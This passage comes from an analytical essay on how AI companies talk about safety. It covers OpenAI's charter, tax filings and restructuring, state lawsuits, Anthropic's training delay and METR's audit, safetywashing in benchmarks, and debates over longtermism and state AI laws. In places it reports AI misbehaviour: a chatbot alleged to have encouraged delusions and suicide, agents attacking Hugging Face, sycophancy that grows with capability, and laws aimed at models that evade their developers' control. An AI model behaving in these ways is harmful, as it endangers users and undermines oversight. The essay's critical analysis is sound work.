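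The charter also contains an unusual promise by OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that this might typically apply when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it left the details to be settled case by case. It would also have judged for itself whether a rival's values were good enough. OpenAI left the promise out when it revised its principles in 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

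The charter's talk of humanity contrasts with the treatment of some of the people who made ChatGPT fit for the public. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, to label text describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to recognise such material. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. Workers told TIME that the texts had scarred them. Gebru recalls a later newspaper interview in which one worker said that five months of the work had changed him so much that he lost his family.

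The labelling was safety work in the ordinary sense, since it protected users from vile text by having other people read it first. When TIME asked about it, OpenAI's spokesperson began by citing the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That response closely fits what the critics describe. The labellers are part of humanity, but this gave them no claim they could bring against OpenAI.

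Still, OpenAI's subcontract with Sama probably protected it from accountability more than its mission to benefit humanity did. Sama employed the labellers, so they would have had to take complaints about pay or counselling to Sama. Clothing brands distance themselves from sewing workshops in the same way, without claiming to benefit humanity. In July 2023, four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

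### "Safely" in the tax returns

OpenAI's non-profit must describe its mission each year in its US tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the wording for 2016 to 2024 and explains that it has some legal force because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
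| 2016 | The original aim is to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money, and to help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 | It drops a promise to share its plans openly |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | It now intends to build general-purpose AI and deploy safe technology itself |
| 2022 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
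| 2024 | It replaces the whole text with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last change drew attention after Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed it. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he points out that "safely" disappeared as OpenAI was becoming a more profit-focused business. Willison's record shows the word only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Fortune (2026) reported, although every earlier version mentioned "safe" technology.

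The deletion is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its mind than it looks. The sentence OpenAI kept nearly matches the one in its 2018 charter, so the company was bringing its tax return into line with an older text. The other phrase it removed, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", is more revealing, because OpenAI was then preparing to give its investors ordinary shares.

### The 2025 restructuring

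Investors in OpenAI's business had already accepted a cap on their profits. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a safety measure, meant to remove the temptation to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The non-profit controlled the business and could override commercial interests, even by cancelling what the company owed its shareholders.

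In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its business should stop answering to its non-profit. *The Punctilio of Humanity*, an essay on OpenAI's duties by the legal scholar Latsonas (2026), opens with a devoted vegan who lectures his friends for years about meat and the fate of humanity, then orders a steak.

Opponents of the plan used OpenAI's mission to argue against the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its charitable purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than "the private gain of any person". The letter points out that building AGI was not itself the mission, and that giving up control over how AGI was built would breach the non-profit's special duty to its beneficiaries.

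In May 2025 the company backed down, writing to California's attorney general that the non-profit would control the new business and become a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). The October restructuring left the non-profit with about 26% of the shares and removed the cap on profits. As conditions, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. They also required that a safety committee of the non-profit be able to stop the release of a model.

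So a sentence that critics might dismiss as empty had some force, because OpenAI had put it in a charity's founding documents, which a state attorney general can enforce. The same words in a blog post would have given the letter's signatories much less to rely on. The cap on profits, which OpenAI had described in a blog post as a safeguard against catastrophe, did not survive.

### Safety claims as evidence in court

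Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits, in which many plaintiffs allege psychological manipulation.

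These cases suggest that talk of safety can also hurt the company. To win a claim of deception, a state generally has to show that the seller told the public something likely to mislead ordinary people about a matter important to them. If OpenAI had sold ChatGPT without mentioning safety, the states would not have had that part of their case.

American courts distinguish between factual claims and "puffery", meaning boasts so vague that no sensible buyer would rely on them. A shop can call its coffee the best in the world, but it can't call regular coffee decaffeinated. "Benefits all of humanity" is close to puffery, while a claim that a product has working protections for thirteen-year-olds is close to a factual claim, because people can check it. The most ambitious promises therefore often carry the least legal risk for a company.

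California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The suit thus seeks to hold the company responsible for what the agents did. OpenAI's years of public warnings may also make it harder for the company to defend itself, because a company that has told legislators its technology could cause serious harm can hardly claim that nobody foresaw it.

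### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has built more of its reputation on safety than OpenAI has. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next large model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. Delaying the training was costly, and Anthropic could have published the essay without doing so, which suggests that it wanted to do more than look careful.

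The six-week delay may make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped. But the estimate doesn't account for the better security that Amodei said the time was for, which could be worth having even if dangerous systems arrive almost as soon.

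METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a better test of whether Anthropic answers to anyone. Anthropic gave it access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration, which is a serious fault because the report is where Anthropic tells the public how dangerous it thinks its systems are.

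The episode counts both for Anthropic and against it. Few companies would let outsiders examine such data and then contradict the company in public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the case. Although METR got an explanation, it could not fine Anthropic or force it to correct anything, and Anthropic could refuse METR access in future.

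On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for a share sale that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for accelerated research. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Investors who buy the shares can sue if such a filing misleads them about something important, but the public that would have to live with the accelerated research has no similar right.

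### How chief executives write about the future

Shortly before these disputes, two chief executives published essays describing what they hoped to achieve. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* appeared in September 2024 and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares the two and finds the same four moves in each, though Amodei's essay is about ten times as long.

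- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who sound like a prophet leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman writes that "deep learning worked", which leaves out everyone who chose to pay for it.
- The author admits a risk, and the admission changes nothing that follows.
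- The company seems indispensable although the essay hardly mentions it. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm, with no sign of where one becomes the other.

Barkett is especially critical of how the essays treat poor countries. Amodei suggests that AI-driven growth might bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade. People there are the main beneficiaries of the future he describes, but they had no part in deciding what it should be or which risks were worth taking to reach it.

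Reading texts this way can make it impossible for any chief executive to pass, because disclaiming grandeur is treated as a trick for seeming trustworthy and claiming it is treated as grandeur. Barkett sees this problem and proposes testing whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. He thinks Amodei fails this test, though he grants that Amodei makes a real effort to work out where more intelligence would stop helping, for example because experiments take time. Barkett also says he has not studied whether readers are persuaded. Two essays can show how the language works, but not that it has let anybody escape a penalty.

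In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examines 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He finds that the executives often introduce a proposal for more technology by acknowledging a risk. But he also finds that their positions vary widely and diverged further after the release of ChatGPT.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, promoters can dismiss concerns about the electricity that data centres use by saying that AGI will solve climate change. Promoters of earlier technologies had to explain how a product would solve a problem, whereas AGI's promoters assume it can solve the problem simply because it is AGI. The institute contrasts this grand language with an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly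 defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

Its best point is that if everything is about to change, what nurses and parents know seems out of date, and engineers seem to be the experts even on nursing. Nurses have argued for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have opposed face recognition in classrooms, because they know things about wards and classrooms that engineers do not. Gebru argues similarly in Truthdig that a student whom a program has falsely accused of cheating doesn't need to know how the program works to know that the accusation is unjust.

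The institute also argued that talk of AGI hides the shallowness of existing systems. This is much less convincing now, given what general models have done in mathematics and computer security. The argument about nurses does not depend on that claim. If anything, who decides how a hospital uses a system matters more when the system is more capable.

### Who counts as humanity

The philosopher Sylvia Wynter argues that Western thought has long treated the prosperous white man as if he represented all human beings. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply this to AI. They suspect that people use "safety" for the harms that would reach such a man, but call harms to others "bias" and leave them to a different field.

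To test this, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

Part of this result follows from how they sorted the papers. They defined safety narrowly, centring it on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classed most work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this, and chose the definition because companies use a similar one when deciding what should make them act. As a check, they looked at how 254 papers focused on race described the harm, regardless of category. Only three used the vocabulary of safety. This was so even when safety measures had caused the harm, as with toxic-language filters that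 wrongly flag African American English.

None of the safety abstracts name Black communities, but only 77 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (1.8%) do. At that rate, about 40 safety abstracts would name them. But only 246 safety abstracts mention any harm to people. If those named Black communities as often as ethics abstracts that mention harm to people, there would be about six. Most of the gap therefore exists because safety researchers write about models and seldom mention people of any race. That still leaves a difference of about six, though Silva and Oduro read only abstracts and may have missed discussions of race later in the papers.

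In the same study, only 28 of the safety field's papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These are among the dangers the field talks about most in public. Companies and institutes publish much of this work in their own reports, which the study did not count. The conference papers it did count were mostly about interpreting models, attacking them and training them to behave.

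The definition matters most in the frameworks that companies publish to say when they will hold back a model. These usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found that most have no trigger for discrimination, so a model could recommend white applicants over equally qualified Black ones nationwide without reaching a threshold at which the company had promised to act. Nvidia's framework does cover "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, which shows that companies can cover discrimination in their frameworks if they want to. Civil-rights law still applies to the companies that leave it out, but a framework is supposed to catch problems before a model is released.

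### Safetywashing

The charge that companies can pass off ordinary progress as safety also comes from within AI safety. Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, use the word "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put all the tests on the same scale and looked for the weighted combination on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings as a percentage. The correlation is negative where more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

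The method closely resembles the one that produced g, and Godfrey Thomson's objection applies here too, since the models need not share any single ability. But Ren and colleagues don't need them to share one, because they only want to know whether a safety score gives a buyer information that the general scores did not.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
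| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous half) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
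| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating what the user believes | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four in the table measure capability about as well as capability tests do. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that the model had become more truthful.

The results at the bottom of the table are more reassuring about the tests than about the models. More capable models were worse at resisting the user's opinion, so a developer could not expect to pass the sycophancy test just by spending more on training. The three tests of bias, which is mainly an AI ethics subject, also measured something other than capability, but QuALITY did not. QuALITY is popular in research on how people might supervise superhuman systems, which Ren and colleagues associate with effective altruists at Google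 DeepMind and Anthropic.

A measure can also be sound in one use and misleading in another. The Brier score is a way to check whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The score is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the truth (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at only 20.1%. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare two methods on the same model.

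A safety test can be useful even when the correlation is high. A model with more medical knowledge will probably give fewer dangerous answers about dosage, which will make patients safer. Ren and colleagues object to counting this safety improvement as a separate achievement. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

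*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review, found that only 38% of the tests it surveyed explicitly based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68% used a single exchange with the model. The states allege harm from ChatGPT that often built up over long conversations, and single-exchange tests would miss such harm.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that called every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its alarms would be correct. It would score 0.69,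 higher than five of the 21 real models.

They also found that three of these tests ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first for not carrying out harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Its first place may be partly due to incompetence, since the test scores an agent as safer if it fails to finish the job. A company that advertised only the favourable result could truthfully call it the safest of the 18 models.

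*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label mostly agreed, while those labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often did not. It suggests that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so tests may disagree without any of them being bad. If the concepts do have several dimensions, a buyer learns very little from the word "safe" without further explanation, and a company should say which test it used, what the test counts as failure and which models it used for comparison.

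### Promises that an outsider can enforce

Readers can judge any statement about safety or benefit by asking whether it creates a duty that someone outside the company can enforce. This often depends more on where the company made the statement than on its wording.

| Statement | Outsiders who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", in its charter | Nobody, on the strength of the charter alone |
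| The charitable purpose in OpenAI's founding documents | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| A safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| ChatGPT is safe for children | State attorneys general and, in some cases, customers |
| Anthropic will delay training by six weeks | Nobody |
| Anthropic has met its threshold for accelerated research, in a securities filing | Regulators and investors, if it is seriously misleading |

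OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares between them, although the name "public benefit corporation" suggests that the public could hold the directors to it. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to other people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

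California has turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, the companies still write the frameworks themselves. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes the discrimination that Silva and Oduro describe.

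Nothing in the table would have helped the labellers in Nairobi. OpenAI could have required Sama to pay them a minimum wage and provide counselling, and could have given them the right to enforce those terms. Those enforceable terms would have helped them more than being included in the company's mission.

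## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

In the conversation that Truthdig published, Gebru suggests that people who talk of saving humanity could live with what happened to the labellers in Nairobi because, on a cosmic view, such harms seem to them like blips on the way to utopia. Torres adds that Bostrom has described the worst disasters of the last century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

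The critics' seventh premise is that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. It combines a moral claim, that longtermist reasoning makes the suffering of living people look negligible, with an empirical claim, that talk of extinction diverts attention, money and legislation from them. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a philosopher could hold an extreme view without affecting how anyone spends money.

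### The arithmetic of future people

Torres sets the 10^58 people who might one day fill the accessible universe against the 1.3 billion now in multidimensional poverty, who lack several basic things at once, such as schooling, clean water and electricity. To compare the two groups, a longtermist multiplies:

expected future people saved = cut in the risk of extinction × number of possible future people

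This equals 1.3 billion if the risk falls by 1.3 × 10^9 ÷ 10^58, or 1.3 × 10^−49, which is roughly the chance of tossing 162 heads in a row. By this reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by that amount would do as much good as rescuing every poor person on earth.

The multiplication is correct, but a reader can reject its assumptions. It treats a person who never comes to exist as a loss comparable to the suffering of someone alive. It also assumes that humanity, if it survives, will fill the accessible universe. Finally, it requires knowing that an action lowers the risk by 10^−49 rather than raising it by the same amount, and nobody could know that about any action.

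*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the probabilities given for an AGI catastrophe. People learn the chance of heads from repeated tosses, but they get the chance of an AGI catastrophe by polling experts about something that has never happened. The paper also objects that adding up expected benefits leaves no place for rights. For example, most people think a government must not torture an innocent prisoner, even if this would slightly improve the odds for billions of others.

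### Brennan's replies

Ozy Brennan, who also criticised the TESCREAL grouping, replies that hardly anyone worried about AI reasons this way. Brennan says such people generally expect advanced AI long before 2100, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. The forecasts have become more extreme since Brennan wrote. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes two 2025 works, "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

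Someone who expects anything like this can leave future people out of the calculation. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and that a research programme could cut this to 4.9%. The programme would save eight million lives on average, about as many as malaria takes in thirteen years. The case for it then depends on whether the 5% is realistic and whether the programme would work. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone in 30 years will worry most about AI, while others will worry more about climate change.

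This seems right about most people who work on AI safety, but Torres also criticised published philosophy. Brennan doesn't deny that Bostrom argued that very small cuts in extinction risk could outweigh many certain deaths, but replies that philosophers in these movements regard such conclusions as a paradox, known as Pascal's mugging. In the paradox, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

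Brennan cites a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that explains why the problem is hard to escape. Suppose you are certain to live one more year, and someone offers to swap this for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Most people would accept, and they would probably also accept the next swap, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 10,000 such swaps, the chance of getting any years at all is about 1 in 22,000. You must therefore refuse a swap that looks good, accept near-certain death for a tiny chance of a gigantic lifespan, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Philosophers who dislike the longtermist answer have to choose one of the others.

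Brennan also says that the movement's large funders, such as Open Philanthropy, take a "portfolio" approach, supporting some charities that help people now and others that mainly affect the future. Brennan compares this to picking the low apples from many trees instead of stripping a single tree. Open Philanthropy has given more to global health than the $336 million that Loi and colleagues say it has directed to AI safety. But this only partly answers Gebru, whose complaint is about AI, because malaria nets don't help someone arrested because face-recognition software misidentified him.

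### The pause letter and the reply to it

The argument about attention became a public dispute in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, or let machines flood the world with propaganda. More than 30,000 people signed within a year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), but no leading company paused.

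"Stochastic Parrots" came first in the letter's alphabetical reference list. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied on 31 March in a statement that DAIR (2023) published. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

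"None" was too strong, because the signatories had mentioned propaganda and job losses and asked for liability for harm that AI causes. But they hadn't mentioned discrimination, the data labellers, or the artists whose work companies had used without permission.

The critics also objected to a footnote that listed eugenics, alongside human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. They said the harm from eugenics was real and had never stopped. Whoever wrote the footnote was plainly against eugenics, but "potentially" understates the harm of a practice that led to tens of thousands of forced sterilisations in America alone.

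The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said that these problems and the dangers of AGI were "not mutually exclusive". It also pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", was unconvinced, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

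Both sides made causal claims with little evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the critics' argument into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. The paper questions the first step because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. It gives more weight to the complaint that technology executives resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves, and accepts that this could distract from present harms.

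### Three survey experiments

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

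Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average difference between people who had read about existential risk and the control group.

| What participants rated | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
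| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the critics were right about individual readers, the figures in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 of a point. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the decrease narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Of the increases in the table, the two in the top row and the one of 0.18 survived the correction.

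The third experiment was larger and did not replicate the fall. Its published figures imply that the true effect on perceived impact is probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

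Some readers have overstated the study's result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. Participants could rate every harm nine out of ten, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose which harms to address. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, so the study did not measure the effect of years of news coverage. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), says the result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

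Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, concern about extinction is less likely to crowd out present harms among the public than among funders and officials.

### Grants, careers and public bodies

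One cause can take money from another only if both depend on the same donors, and research on AI's present harms and research on extinction mostly don't. Gebru's institute, DAIR, for example, received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021. In August 2023, five months after the pause letter, Ford gave it another $1.1 million over two years, which raised the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. So money for work on present harms grew while extinction was in the headlines. It might have grown faster otherwise, but there is little reason to think Open Philanthropy would have given its $336 million to DAIR.

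A government body with a single budget is a better place to look for crowding out, and the critics have a good example in Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government set it up in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias. Most of these risks fall well short of extinction, but the institute did explicitly set discrimination aside in favour of graver dangers.

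There is less evidence about careers. Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but a field can grow without drawing researchers from another. A better test would be to check what the people who published on discrimination in 2020 work on now.

Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. The following year, Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. This is good evidence of access, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with jobs, elections and privacy, so the access doesn't seem to have pushed present concerns off the agenda.

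### What the state laws cover

The recent state laws on advanced AI fit the critics' account better. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois adopted nearly the same wording in SB 315. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It also requires the model to be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

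Discrimination can do enormous harm without meeting this definition. Suppose employers use a chatbot to screen applications, and it unfairly rejects 100,000 Black applicants, each of whom loses $20,000 in wages, for a total of $2 billion. But lost wages are not damage to property, 100,000 rejections are hardly a single incident, and unfair screening isn't among the three kinds of conduct.

Other laws do cover it, as the table shows.

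| Law | Harm it addresses | Who has to comply | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination by AI in employment | Employers | No |
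| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias in hiring and promotion software | Employers and employment agencies | Yes, every year |
| Federal civil-rights laws | Discrimination in work, housing and lending | Employers, landlords and lenders | No |

Illinois passed its discrimination law, HB 3773, in 2024, two years before its catastrophe law, SB 315. New York City began enforcing its discrimination law in 2023, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact. So legislators in these places added rules about catastrophe without replacing those about discrimination. Three states are too few to prove much, and a legislature keen to regulate AI will probably pass both kinds of rules.

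The audits have drawn the sharpest complaint. SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an outsider every year to check that it has followed the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws have no such requirement. The Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, argued in an October 2026 editorial that the audits "ask only whether the machines might end the world", not "whether they are ending us". It gave examples from policing, medicine and housing. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false face match. In Chicago, Michael Williams spent nearly a year in jail based on an alert from a gunshot detector that had first classed the sound as a firework. The screening company SafeRent paid $2.3 million over scores that penalised tenants with housing vouchers.

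The editorial exaggerates a little, because 51 serious injuries fall far short of extinction. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new model, and the auditor must check that they did. Gebru and Mitchell asked for the same information in their model cards, though a company could satisfy the law with a very broad description.

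But the newspaper is right that no auditor will have to look for bias. Adding a bias test to SB 315 would not have helped the people in the newspaper's examples, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a gunshot detector or a tenant score needs far less. The Crusader's other demand, that Congress pass the AI Civil Rights Act, fits these cases better, because that bill is about the decisions people make with software, whatever the size of the model. States are relying on consumer law to deal with general chatbots that give teenagers bad advice, as in their suits against OpenAI.

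### The removal of safeguards against bias

Federal policy suggests that a change of president was a more direct cause of the neglect of present harms than talk of extinction. In October 2023, with extinction still prominent in the news, President Biden signed an executive order that covered both kinds of risk. It directed agencies to guard against discrimination, fraud and job losses, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump ended both sets of measures when he revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

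In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism*, the legal scholar Spencer Overton describes how the Trump administration put global dominance in AI ahead of safeguards. It barred federal agencies from buying AI that developers had adjusted to reduce bias, and in December 2025 it singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an obstacle to innovation. Overton sees these steps as part of a wider attack on protections for minorities. Even if he is wrong about the motive, the steps discourage efforts to reduce bias in AI.

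A change to civil-rights enforcement may matter more than any of these. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give the lowest priority to disparate-impact cases, in which an applicant can challenge a hiring method that rejects one group far more often than another, even if nobody meant it to. Such a case is often the only practical way to challenge hiring software, because intent is rarely provable when software does the screening. As a rule of thumb, regulators become suspicious when one group's success rate is below four-fifths of another's. If software passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black ones, the ratio is 60%, and the employer may have to show that the job requires the test.

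Officials justified these decisions by citing innovation, competition with other countries and what they considered ideological bias, not the danger of extinction. Gebru's more recent complaint about geopolitical rivalry therefore describes the decisions better than the original premise. People who worry about catastrophe have fared little better in Washington. The Crusader, citing the *Washington Post*, says the administration took safety experts' recommendations in October 2026 and sidelined the experts.

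### AlgorithmWatch and the long term

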